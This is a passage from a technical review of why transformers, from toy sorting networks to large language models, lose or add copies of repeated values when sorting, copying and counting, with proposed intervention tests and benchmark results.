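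The network that writes [2, 5, 5, 8, 8] drops the last copy in a run, where comparing counts gives the weakest signal. The signal falls from 0.5 after one 5 to 0.2 after two, so a network that continues only when the signal is at least 0.25 would stop there. Given four 5s, it would write three.

Two other mechanisms could drop the same copy. The network may have learned to write at most two copies, perhaps because longer runs were rare in training, and it would then write two 5s even when the input contained more. Or it may compare the number of larger values with the number of places left. If it moves on to 8 too early, one place remains and no number is larger than 8, so this rule makes it write 8 again. Adding other numbers to the list while keeping three 5s makes counting places harder but does not change the comparison of copies.

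The 6 in [2, 5, 5, 6, 8] breaks the condition that every number in the output comes from the input. This is the error to expect from an imprecise order-statistic rule. For the fourth place, the formula that Qi and Zhong found gives the correct 5 a score of 14.5, 6 a score of 14 and 8 a score of 13, so a small error produces the 6. However, the number with the second-highest score doesn't always predict the network's error. Their network once wrote a 5 between a 0 and a run of 9s, where the formula ranks 8 second.

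The 6 could also come from a head that divides its attention between 5 and 8. This requires an output-value table in which attending to a number also raises the output scores of its neighbours. If the table has large entries only on the diagonal, dividing attention mainly raises the scores of 5 and 8 themselves.

Networks that read numbers digit by digit can also produce new numbers by combining parts of different inputs. Zhao and colleagues found that their sorting networks often did this. In one common pattern, two numbers exchange their last digits, so 4652 and 4718 would become 4658 and 4712. The output then has the right digits in total but the wrong numbers, so the score must count whole numbers. A network cannot combine numbers this way when each number is a single token.

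### Checks inside the network

Outputs alone often leave several rules in play, but editing what the network has to work with can separate them. Suppose it has correctly written 2, 5, 5 for the input [2, 5, 5, 5, 8]. One edit replaces the last output token, 5, with 8. Another keeps the tokens but changes the positional encoding of the current token to that of the next place, as if the network were about to write the fifth number. The rules then predict:

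| Rule | No edit | Last output changed to 8 | Position moved one place later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor rule | 8 | no larger value | 8 |
| Smallest item not yet written | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Order-statistic rule | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Comparing copies | 5 | no larger value | 5 |
| Counting places left | 5 | 8 | 8 |

These predictions follow from the rules but have not been tested on trained networks. They assume that a network that counts places reads its position from the encoding. If it counts the written tokens instead, moving the position should have no effect.

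Both edits create contexts that never occur in training, so an unexpected answer may mean only that the edit disrupted the network. Making the same edits on lists without repeated values shows how much damage the edits do alone. Removing positional encodings altogether is riskier. In preliminary experiments, Gatmiry and colleagues found that networks with positional encodings learned to have each token attend to itself and came to depend on this for accurate sorting. Without the encodings, such a network might fail on any list.

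Attention to each copy provides another clue. If the network marks items as used, one of the input 5s should lose attention each time the network writes a 5. If it compares counts, all the input 5s should keep similar attention, and the 5s already written should offset their effect. Under the order-statistic rule, attention should be fairly even over the whole input, including the 2 and the 8. A single layer without positional encoding has to give all the input 5s equal attention, so equal attention is informative only in networks that can attend to the copies differently.

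One can check score margins by comparing the correct token's lead with log n, then multiplying all attention scores by a constant above one, which sharpens the attention without changing which token scores highest. If the missing 8 now appears in [2, 5, 5, 5, 5], the copies of 5 had probably outweighed it. If a network that drops 5s still drops them, the rule is the more likely cause.

A second mechanism may hide the effect of an edit. In two-stage networks, Gatmiry and colleagues separately redirected the first layer's direct route to the output and the second layer's attention towards a chosen number. When the correct next number was only one higher than the current one, each edit could change the prediction, and on about 20% of inputs either edit worked on its own. When the correct number was 20 higher, the first layer's direct route had almost no influence, while redirecting the second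 layer's attention worked nearly every time. A mechanism for ties may also have a backup, so removing one part and seeing no change does not prove that the part was unused.

Running the test on networks whose rule is known, such as Lindner and colleagues' two compiled sorters, can show whether the test works. On [2, 5, 5, 5, 8], one of these sorters, `sort_unique`, assigns the ranks 0, 1, 1, 1 and 4. The third and fourth places receive no number, but the 8 still lands in the right place. The position of the 8 distinguishes ranking without a tie-break from the successor rule, which writes the 8 too early. The other sorter, which handles duplicates, should pass. If it fails, something is wrong with the test or the compiler's settings.

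### Close values and wide gaps

Ties change the spacing of the numbers in a list, and spacing alone can cause errors. Gatmiry and colleagues showed this with lists of distinct numbers between 1 and 256. Some lists contained a run of consecutive integers in shuffled order, and the researchers scored only the predictions within the run.

When the training and test lists had 32 numbers, single-stage networks got 89% of these predictions right on lists of consecutive integers, although they sorted random lists of that length perfectly. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of the consecutive lists would be sorted without a mistake. Two-stage networks made no errors. Random sampling produces a consecutive list with probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so the training data contained none. Close neighbours were far more common in training lists of 64 numbers, and even the single-stage networks trained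 on those scored 100%.

Wide gaps between values also caused failures. Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with one large empty interval and scored the networks only on the step across it. All the networks handled gaps below 16, but each failed abruptly above some larger size. This limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists, where wide gaps are rarer. Two-stage networks usually coped with wider gaps than single-stage ones.

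A test with repeated values can have both problems. A tie is a gap of zero, so a network that cannot separate 5 from 6 may also mishandle two 5s. Repeats also leave fewer different values to cover the range. In a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 256, having only four different values raises the average gap between them from about 15 to about 51. A network that counted copies perfectly could still fail because of these wider gaps.

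For [2, 5, 5, 5, 8], the list [2, 5, 6, 7, 8] controls for close values and [2, 3, 4, 5, 8] controls for the step from 5 to 8. Scoring predictions within a run of equal numbers separately from those between runs also helps, because average loss can hide differences between them. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the loss on closely spaced lists separately and found that it stopped falling while the loss on ordinary lists was still falling.

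### Is it fair to test what training left out?

The rules "sort the list and keep every copy" and "sort the different values" fit training lists of distinct numbers equally well. One can therefore object that [2, 5, 8] is a reasonable answer, because the training data doesn't show whether to keep repeated values.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) make this objection precise in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They divide a task into steps, each of which takes the results of earlier steps as input. Training data are fair if they include every input that each step can receive, so that a learner can solve the whole task by memorising the steps. They consider it unfair, for example, to test a law of logic when the training data omit that whole pattern of reasoning.

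By this standard, distinct lists are unfair training for handling ties. One step compares how many copies of the current value are in the input and in the output. In training, both counts are always one and the answer is always to move on, so the network gets no examples of what to do when the input has two copies and the output has one.

The objection is right that a failure here does not show that the network learned its training task badly, or that its design cannot handle ties. But the test can still reveal which rule the network learned, because the possible rules give different outputs on repeated values, even though training favoured none of them.

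A fairer test of learning would include some ties in training. Even numbers could occur up to four times in the training lists and odd numbers up to twice, and the test could use three or four copies of odd numbers. Training would include every count that the comparison needs, though not for every number. A network that counts copies the same way for all numbers should pass. This test is still harder than what Geiger and colleagues require, because their learner also receives the correct result of every step during training.

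Another approach is to train the finished network briefly on lists with ties. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) distinguishes three outcomes. If the network improves on the difficult cases and stays as accurate on the original test, the original data probably lacked variety. If it does not improve, the difficult cases have exposed a weakness in the model. If its accuracy on the original test falls, the new examples conflict with the old ones in some way.

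A single layer without positional encoding can serve as a control for this method. No choice of weights lets it handle ties at variable lengths, so further training cannot fully repair it. If further training repaired another network, that would show that the design can learn to count copies, but not that the network had already learned to, since the training changes the weights.

### What a failure or a pass can establish

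An exact procedure predicts one output for each list, so a single different output refutes the claim that the network carries it out without error. The output [2, 5, 8, 8, 8] refutes that claim for selection sort, counting sort and every other correct procedure. If the claim allows for imprecision, one failure is not enough to refute it. For that claim to hold, the errors must occur where the procedure would be least precise, and their frequency must change as the procedure predicts.

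A wrong output does not identify the procedure a model uses, because many faulty procedures give the same output. The successor rule explains [2, 5, 8, 8, 8], but so does a correct count that another head overrides. Testing more lists can rule out some explanations, but no test of outputs can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output for every list.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an exact example of this limit in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They built two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

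Similarly, passing the test does not prove that a model uses a particular invariant. Lee and colleagues' best sorting network made no errors on any possible input, but it predicted every position at once. It therefore had no partial output to subtract from the input and could not have used selection sort's invariant. Passing on a sample of lists proves even less, because the model may still fail on rare lists.

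To show that a network represents how many copies of a value are left to write, an experiment has to change that internal information and see the output change with it. He and colleagues use interchange interventions, which replace the activity of chosen parts of a network with their activity on another input. In a sorting test, the network could process [2, 5, 5, 7, 8] after writing 2, 5, 5, when no 5 remains. The experimenter would then replace one head's activity with its activity on [2, 5, 5, 5, 8] after the same outputs, when one 5 remains. If the network now writes another 5, the head carries information that affects whether the network repeats the value.

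But that information may not be a count. If the earlier outputs are correct, a copy of 5 remains exactly when the next number is 5. A head that already encodes the next number would therefore pass this test without representing how many copies are left. To distinguish a count from the next number, one can look for activity that varies with the number of remaining copies, then change that activity before the network has computed its next output.

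Such experiments also need enough trials. He et al. examined claims that a small set of attention heads carries the answer to a language task. The usual practice is to estimate accuracy and judge the claim directly from that estimate. With 100 prompts per candidate set, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time.

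Even complete access to a network's internals may not leave a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could match the internal states of one network. An internal check on a sorting network can therefore favour one rule over the others tested, but a rule nobody has proposed may fit just as well.

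## Do repeated tokens break copying in the same way?

A transformer can copy a list without comparing values, but it has to track its position in the input. One common way to do this is to search the input for the last token it wrote. Sorting by the successor rule also relies on the last token, so repeats cause trouble in both tasks, although the missing information differs.

### Looking up the last token

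*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads as attention heads that perform the simplest form of copying from context. If the current token is *a*, and an earlier *a* was followed by *b*, the head attends to that *b* and makes it more likely as the next token. This takes two layers. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Born a Transformer* that a head in an earlier layer stores the preceding token at each position. The induction head then attends to a position whose stored token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

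In the RASP-L copying program of Zhou and colleagues, a start marker comes before both the input and the copy, and an end marker closes the input. To copy a c d b, the program looks up the start marker and finds a, then looks up a and finds c, and so on until it looks up b and finds the end marker. Each token occurs once in the input, so every lookup has one answer.

With a b a c, two of the lookups have more than one answer:

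| Written so far | Current token | Tokens that came after it earlier in the context | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | start marker | a | a |
| a | a | b, c | b |
| a b | b | a | a |
| a b a | a | b, c, b | c |
| a b a c | c | end marker | end marker |

Zhou and colleagues' program always takes the earliest match, so it would write b after every a and a after every b, and never stop. A program that took the latest match would write a, then c, then stop, losing two tokens. The successor rule fails in similar ways. It repeats the first number forever if it uses "at least" and drops copies if it uses "greater than".

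A head that averages over all matches does no better. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, model an induction head as predicting each token in proportion to how often it has followed the current one. Under this model, b and c each get half the weight after the first a. After the second a, the correct token is c, but b gets two thirds of the weight because the copy already contains an a followed by b. In sorting, too, the copies of a number already written add weight to the wrong answer.

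Any repeated token leads to a conflict like this somewhere. If a token occurs twice in the input and the same token follows it both times, then that next token also occurs twice, and the same reasoning applies to it. The later of the two stretches eventually reaches the end marker, which appears only once, so the two must differ by then.

Sorting and copying require different information to resolve the conflict. The 5s in a sorting task are interchangeable, so the network only has to track how many are left. In copying, each a has its own place, so the network has to track which one it has reached. Counting can help here too, because a network that has just written the second a could use that count to find the second a in the input. But it still has to find that particular a, which sorting never requires.

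The usual test for induction heads would rarely reveal the problem. *Copy-Paste Language Models* uses a sequence of random tokens repeated once, so that copying predicts every token in the second half. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 96% of random 64-token sequences contain no duplicates before they are repeated. The test therefore almost never requires the network to choose between matches, much like sorting lists of distinct numbers.

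### Copying with 100 tokens and with two

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested how repeats affect copying, using networks with six layers and eight heads per layer. Some networks copied strings of distinct tokens from an alphabet of 100, while others copied strings made from only two tokens, so any string longer than two tokens contained a repeat. As in their sorting experiments, they varied the maximum training length, tested on strings of 50 tokens and scored each output as a whole.

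Networks trained to copy strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly, but when the strings contained only two different tokens, the networks failed on lengths beyond those in training. Zhou and colleagues explain that an induction head no longer helps when tokens repeat, so the network would have to calculate which input position comes next. RASP-L leaves out such calculations because they are hard for transformers to learn in a way that works at every length.

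This failure differs from the one predicted for sorting. The two-token networks saw repeats throughout training but failed to generalize to longer strings, while the prediction for sorting concerns networks that have never seen a repeat. Zhou and colleagues report no test of their distinct-token networks on strings with repeats, which would have been a closer parallel.

The two conditions also differ in alphabet size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition. Drawing tokens with replacement from the alphabet of 100 would have been a useful control. A string of 50 would contain about 40 different tokens, and only about one string in three million would have no repeats.

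### Matching on several tokens

Alphabet size matters because a network can match more than one token at a time. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a copying mechanism that Jelassi and co-workers had proposed. Each position stores the n tokens before it. To continue the copy, the network finds the place in the input where the stored tokens match the last n tokens written, and copies the token there.

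Matching on the last two tokens is enough to copy a b a c. The first a comes after the start marker and the second comes after b, so the pair "start marker, a" is followed by b and the pair "b, a" is followed by c. To copy a b c a b d, the network has to match on three tokens, because the pair "a, b" is followed by c the first time and d the second.

For any n, the method fails when a stretch of n tokens repeats, for the same reason single-token lookup fails when one token repeats. Hou and colleagues therefore assume that no stretch of n tokens occurs twice. This holds with high probability for uniformly random strings, up to lengths that grow exponentially with n.

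A smaller alphabet requires a larger n. In a random string of 50 tokens drawn with replacement from 100 possible tokens, the chance that some three-token stretch repeats is about 0.1%. With two possible tokens, the network has to match on 15 tokens to bring the chance of a repeat down to about 1%. Zhou and colleagues' two-token condition was therefore close to the hardest case, and networks might have done much better on strings with repeats from the larger alphabet.

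This method fails on long runs of a repeated token, whatever the alphabet. A run of n + 1 copies of a contains the stretch of n copies twice. The correct next token is another a after the first stretch, but whatever ends the run after the second. Matching on n tokens can therefore copy runs of at most n tokens.

### Which copying rules extend to longer inputs?

Huang, Yang and colleagues formalise Zhou and colleagues' explanation. They study an idealised form of training that picks, for each context length n, a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and nearly as simple as possible. Their measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. They prove that once n is large enough, these transformers are also correct up to length n, provided that a single fixed procedure solves the task at every length and uses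 position only in limited ways, such as looking a bounded distance back.

An induction head meets this condition because it uses position only to look one token back. The theorem therefore guarantees that its lookup rule extends to longer inputs. The rule is defined for every string, but it agrees with copying only when no token repeats. With a fixed alphabet, strings without repeats cannot be longer than the alphabet.

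For arbitrary strings, they prove that no such fixed procedure exists. Suppose Alice has the first half of a sequence of 2N tokens and Bob has the second. For any procedure of the allowed kind, a message of C log N bits from Alice, where C is a constant, is enough for Bob to work out everything the network computes in the second half. But if the first half is an arbitrary string made from two distinct tokens, Bob needs N bits to reproduce it. N grows faster than C log N, so for long strings the message is too short.

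This result means that the transformers picked by the idealised training have to become more complex as strings with repeats get longer, for example by using more layers or greater precision. It doesn't rule out transformers copying such strings. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained networks on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The networks copied the longer strings well when no token repeated and poorly when tokens did repeat, as the theory predicts.

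Veitsman and colleagues applied the theory to a simpler task, in which the network receives a string and a query token and must return the token next to the query's first or last occurrence. An allowed procedure can find the neighbour of the first occurrence. Each position checks whether its token has appeared before, and the induction head ignores the positions where it has. The researchers prove that no allowed procedure can find the neighbour of the last occurrence.

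They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect for first occurrences and fell for last occurrences. Both tasks used the same kind of strings, with the same repeats, so neither repetition nor alphabet size can explain the difference. Performance depends on whether a simple rule picks out the right match. Copying has no such rule, because the model must find the first occurrence of a token at one step and a later one at another.

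In both forward and reverse copying tasks, accuracy again stayed perfect for strings without repeats and fell for strings with them. The two sets of strings again seem to use different alphabets, since the examples with repeats contain only digits while those without mix letters and digits.

Veitsman and colleagues also disabled the induction heads. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy on forward copying dropped to zero, which shows that these models depended on those heads. The experiment used only strings without repeats, so it does not show what the heads do when there are several matches.

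### Copying in pretrained language models

Large language models learn from far more varied text than these small networks, and they copy short strings well even when tokens repeat. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion. They used 1,500 strings of letters and digits at each length from 10 to 50, with five worked examples in the prompt. Forward copying was close to perfect with or without repeats.

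This is less surprising given how rarely even short stretches repeat. If the characters came uniformly from all 62 letters and digits, only about 0.5% of strings of 50 would contain a repeated three-character stretch, so a three-character match would nearly always find the right place. The same models found it much harder to find the neighbour of a repeated query token, even for first occurrences. In that task, the query is a single token, with no preceding tokens from the string to help locate it.

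To make copying harder, Veitsman and colleagues wrote 1,500 paragraphs of about 500 tokens from shuffled "lorem ipsum" text, in which some words and whole sentences repeat. They aligned each output with its original and found the token at which each error began. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens came after it in different places. Nearly all errors began at ambiguous tokens. In one case, the paragraph should have ended after "magnam", but the model wrote "velit", which had followed an earlier "magnam", and went on to repeat a whole phrase.

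An induction head with competing matches would produce errors of this kind. The strength of this evidence depends on how common ambiguous tokens are. They make up about 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph, but they could fill more than 45% of the positions, because each must occur at least twice while an unambiguous token may occur only once. Veitsman and colleagues do not report the share of positions.

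Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, varied repetition while keeping the alphabet and the length fixed. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 binary tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped each token with some probability. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when fewer tokens were flipped and more of the repeated blocks stayed intact.

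This comes much closer to isolating repetition than comparing 100 tokens with two does. It also counts against the idea that regular strings should be easier because a person could describe them briefly.

### Repeats in the training data

Wen and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on binary strings of up to 100 tokens. Networks trained on uniformly random strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly when one token was much more common than the other, which makes long stretches more likely to repeat. When the training strings had unequal proportions of the two tokens, the networks copied every type of string almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. Qi and Zhong's sorting network likewise needed lists with long runs in its training data, not just occasional repeats.

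The attention patterns of one of these small networks suggest that it mixes methods. Some attention went to the markers around the input, which a network can use to compute positions, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. On a string the network got wrong, the last layer attended to the correct token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. Qi and Zhong suspected that their sorting network similarly mixed two rules.

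*Copying Under Repetition* measures the effect of repeats over a wider range. The networks copied strings of 26 letters, with lengths of up to 2,000 in training. A tenth of the training strings were random, a tenth consisted of a single letter, and the rest were made of runs of varying length. The table gives the share of strings just under 2,000 letters that the networks copied without any error, averaged over three training runs:

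| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Sinusoidal (fixed waves added to each token) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotary (rotates queries and keys) | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi (penalises distant tokens) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi (limits some heads to nearby tokens) | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
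| VO-rotation (rotates value vectors) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Within each row, the alphabet and network are the same and the lengths are nearly equal, so the differences come from how the letters repeat. All five standard encodings do worse on both repetitive types than on random letters. The figures are uncertain because there were only three runs, especially the 25.7% for rotary encoding, which varied widely between runs.

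In the last column, each string repeats a single letter, so there is no order to preserve and the only difficulty is to write the right number of copies and stop. The network has to compare the number of copies it has written with the number in the input, which it also has to do to sort repeated numbers.

### Copying by position

A network that tracks its position in the copy can ignore repeats, just as the order-statistic rule does in sorting. But the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the string, so a head that always attends the same distance back works for only one length. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer whose positional encoding reflects only the distances between tokens can copy every binary string of up to five tokens. Two layers with rotary encoding can copy all strings up to a maximum length set by the size of the weights.

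They address this by numbering the tokens by row and column, with each line break starting a new row. If the input is on one line and the copy on another, a token and its copy are a fixed number of columns apart, whatever the length of the string. One-layer networks with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 tokens, copied strings up to 1,000 times longer without error.

VO-rotation, the encoding in the last row of the table, measures positions from markers instead. *Copying Under Repetition* describes a construction in which heads in the first layer attend to the marker before the input or the marker before the copy. The encoding rotates the vector each head retrieves by an amount that depends on the distance to the marker. The second layer then finds the input token that is one place further from its marker than the current token is from its own. After the last letter, it finds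 the end marker, so the network also stops at the right point.

Each first-layer head in the trained networks records the distance only as a remainder after division by 5, 7, 11 or 13. Together, the four remainders identify every distance below 5,005 (5 × 7 × 11 × 13), where they start to repeat. Although the longest training strings had 2,000 letters, the networks copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly. At 5,008 letters, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. A network that matched letters should not fail at that length, so the sudden drop is strong evidence that these networks learned to copy by position.

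## Do large language models lose or add copies too?

Pretrained language models copy text less accurately when it repeats itself, and early ones also lost copies of repeated values when they sorted. *Graph of Thoughts* (2023), which describes a way of splitting a problem into parts for a language model, tested models on sorting lists of digits. Beyond a certain length, the models could not sort the lists reliably because they output the wrong number of copies.

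*Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a complete example. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 (the paper doesn't make clear which) the code for bubble sort and a list of 30 numbers, including four 58s, two 6s and two 34s. The output was in order and kept both 6s and both 34s, but only three of the 58s. The researchers often saw errors like this in both models.

The successor rule doesn't explain this output, since it would have left only one copy of each value, 25 numbers in all. Losing one copy from the longest run is consistent with an imprecise comparison of counts, though a single list is weak evidence. The researchers guess that four 58s in a row was too improbable a continuation. They had already set to zero the "presence penalty", an option that discourages a model from reusing tokens.

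### Lists in which every item appears twice

SortBench, which Herbold published in April 2025, is a much larger test. Its three basic tasks use whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, decimals in the same range and English words. Nine advanced tasks use harder items, such as negative numbers, random letters and number words to sort alphabetically. None of these lists contains a repeat. Six diagnostic tasks reuse each basic task in two ways, once with the list already sorted and once with every item appearing twice. Each task has ten lists at each of eight lengths, from 2 to 256 items, and models are instructed to return only the sorted list.

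The order score is 1 minus the average of two fractions: the share of all pairs in the wrong order and the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. The faithfulness score covers lost and added items. A model that wrote only one copy of each doubled item would have a perfect order score and a faithfulness score of 0.75. Longer lists count for more, so the lists of 256 items account for about half of each result.

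| Model | Faithfulness, basic lists | Faithfulness, diagnostic lists | Order, basic lists | Order, diagnostic lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.709 | 0.803 | 0.989 | 0.980 |
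| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.694 | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.991 |

The diagnostic figures average the doubled lists with the already sorted ones, which are presumably easier, but they still limit how low the scores on doubled lists could be. A model that always dropped the second copy could average at most 0.875, even if it reproduced every sorted list perfectly, and five of the seven models scored higher. GPT-4o must have scored at least 0.995 on the doubled lists alone, and o3-mini at least 0.98, both above the same model's score on basic lists. If the doubled lists had the stated lengths, they contained half as many different items, which may have helped.

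Short lists give the clearest evidence. o3-mini's average score over all 18 tasks was perfect at every length up to 16, so it must have sorted every doubled list of those lengths correctly. The successor rule would fail on every such list with four or more items.

The remaining errors were mostly in which items appeared, since the order scores on diagnostic lists were all 0.98 or higher. Herbold reports that the models both dropped items and added new ones on long lists, but the published scores do not separate the two. Ties do not seem to be the main cause. The faithfulness of o3-mini fell on long doubled lists of words, but also on long lists of random letters and of very small decimals, which had no repeats. In all of these lists, each item takes many tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet altered lists of words and decimals of every kind but reliably preserved whole numbers, the items closest to those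 in the toy task.

### What is known about newer models

All seven of those models date from 2024 or early 2025. No published test from 2026 appears to measure how well newer models write out sorted lists with many repeats. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, where they asked models to pick the correctly sorted version of a digit sequence from four options. The sequences had up to 1,600 items, so most of the longer ones consisted largely of repeats. The wrong options had items swapped, left out or replaced.

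Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly on 61% of the 18 questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro chose correctly on all of them. This is progress on a task where copies matter. But choosing an answer is easier than writing one, because the model only has to check the places where the options differ and cannot lose track of its own output.

Large language models still have trouble writing long runs. *Copying Under Repetition* reports that frontier models that accurately copy random strings fail to copy strings of one repeated character. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third.

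Counting also has a limit, although it can be high. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model counted repeated items correctly up to 317, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. The separator between items can matter a great deal. In another result, a frontier model counted the letter "a" up to 89 with commas but only up to 19 with section signs. A rule that doesn't allow for repeats would fail at the second copy, whatever the separator.

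### A count that does not reach the answer

Counting copies is only part of what a sorter must do, but it is easier to study inside a model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five small Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One prompt asked how often "apple" occurred in a list of ten apples. Another replaced one apple with "banana", and a control asked for the number of words in a list of ten different ones. The answers were:

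| Model | Ten apples, spaces (correct: 10) | Ten apples, commas (correct: 10) | Nine apples and a banana, spaces (correct: 9) | Ten different words, spaces (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | conflicting reports | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, so accuracy in each cell is either 0% or 100%. The paper reports 100% for Qwen2.5-1.5B with commas in its main results, but states in an appendix that no separator corrected the answer. Llama-3.2-3B also miscounted ten different words, so its problem is not confined to repeats.

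Venkatesh then used linear probes to look for the count inside the models. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a network's internal vectors. The probes used prompts with 3 to 15 copies. In Llama-3.2-1B, they explained more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the embedding, although the model answered 8 for a list of 10. The probes also recovered the count in the other two models that failed.

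Every apple added to these prompts also makes them one token longer, so a probe could be detecting prompt length instead of the number of apples. Using lists of a fixed length with a varying number of apples would separate the two.

A feed-forward layer late in the network, at roughly 85–93% of its depth, changed the leading prediction to the wrong answer. Venkatesh interprets this as the layer overwriting a correct count, which fits Llama-3.2-3B fairly well. For ten apples, the model's leading prediction was 10 just before the layer and 14 just after it. When Venkatesh replaced the layer's output with its average on lists of different words, the model's answers for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples became 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, with three correct and the rest off by one.

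"Overwrites" seems too strong a word for Llama-3.2-1B. Before the layer, the model's leading prediction was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples, so the readable count was not yet determining the answer. Turning the layer off changed some answers but never produced a correct one.

### Why the toy explanation does not simply carry over

A one-layer sorter without positions fails because its attention output lacks the information it needs. If Venkatesh's probes do read the count, the Llama models fail because they write a different number from the count they represent internally. More training on repeated values might help both kinds of model, but a better way of counting would help only the sorter.

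The attention measurements support the same conclusion, because attention did not collapse onto a few copies when a model failed. Venkatesh measured entropy, which is higher when attention spreads more evenly over the list. Qwen2.5-3B counted the ten apples correctly and miscounted the list with the banana, yet its average entropy was 2.04 on the first and 2.03 on the second. The 7B model was also right on the first and wrong on the second, with averages of 2.13 and 2.12. The three models that failed on ten apples had values in a similar range, between 2.05 and 2.17.

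In 10 of the 3B model's 36 layers, the banana got two to four times as much attention as an apple, but the model still answered 10.

This does not test every way attention could go wrong. Attention can spread evenly over the copies without preserving how many there are. Venkatesh also measured entropy only within the list, leaving out the rest of the prompt, so the measurement cannot show whether many copies together draw attention away from some other token. The log n condition for small sorters concerns that effect.

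It is also unclear how far the late-layer account extends. Llama-3.2-1B counted ten 0s and ten 1s correctly, but it answered 9 for ten 7s and 8 for every repeated word or letter tested. A model that sorts numbers might never trigger the same fault. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) compared seven open chat models on the simpler task of giving a list's length and found different patterns of errors in different families. Qwen models and the largest Gemma often replaced an odd length with a nearby even number, Llama tended to count too few, and OLMo tended to give one of a few medium-sized numbers. No single change to a late layer repaired them all. Some newer models no longer have this problem on short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters gave the correct length for every list of up to 20 items.

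### What a large model has that a small sorter lacks

Small sorters can be expected to drop copies mainly because training on distinct numbers penalises every repeat. Ordinary text and code contain plenty of repeated words, equal table entries and sorted lists with ties, so training on them should teach a language model that a value can follow itself. Long runs of one value are much rarer, and Qi and Zhong's network shows that a transformer trained on frequent ties can still handle long runs poorly.

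Large models also have many layers and positional information, so the proof for one layer without positions does not apply to them. They could in principle keep track of copies, but SortBench tested only their outputs, so it does not show whether they do.

A model that reasons in writing can keep a tally or cross off items as it goes, much as the mask does in Yan and colleagues' network. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found that GPT-5 put events in order without error at every list length when it reasoned at medium or high effort, but got worse on longer lists at low effort. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and found that the median change in how far they could count was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

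A model can even lose copies by reasoning, because it may drop an item each time it rewrites the list. Herbold saw this in DeepSeek-R1, which often repeated the list many times while checking it and ended with a worse result.

Running code avoids most of these problems. Python's `sorted` function keeps every copy, so the model only has to pass the list in and the result out. If the list is stored in a file, the model doesn't have to retype anything. In one of Herbold's trials, a summary of o3-mini's reasoning mentioned that `sorted` would be more convenient. A correct list produced by code is just as useful, but it isn't evidence about how the network itself would sort. To compare a large language model fairly with a small transformer, researchers have to turn off code execution and report how much reasoning they allowed the model.

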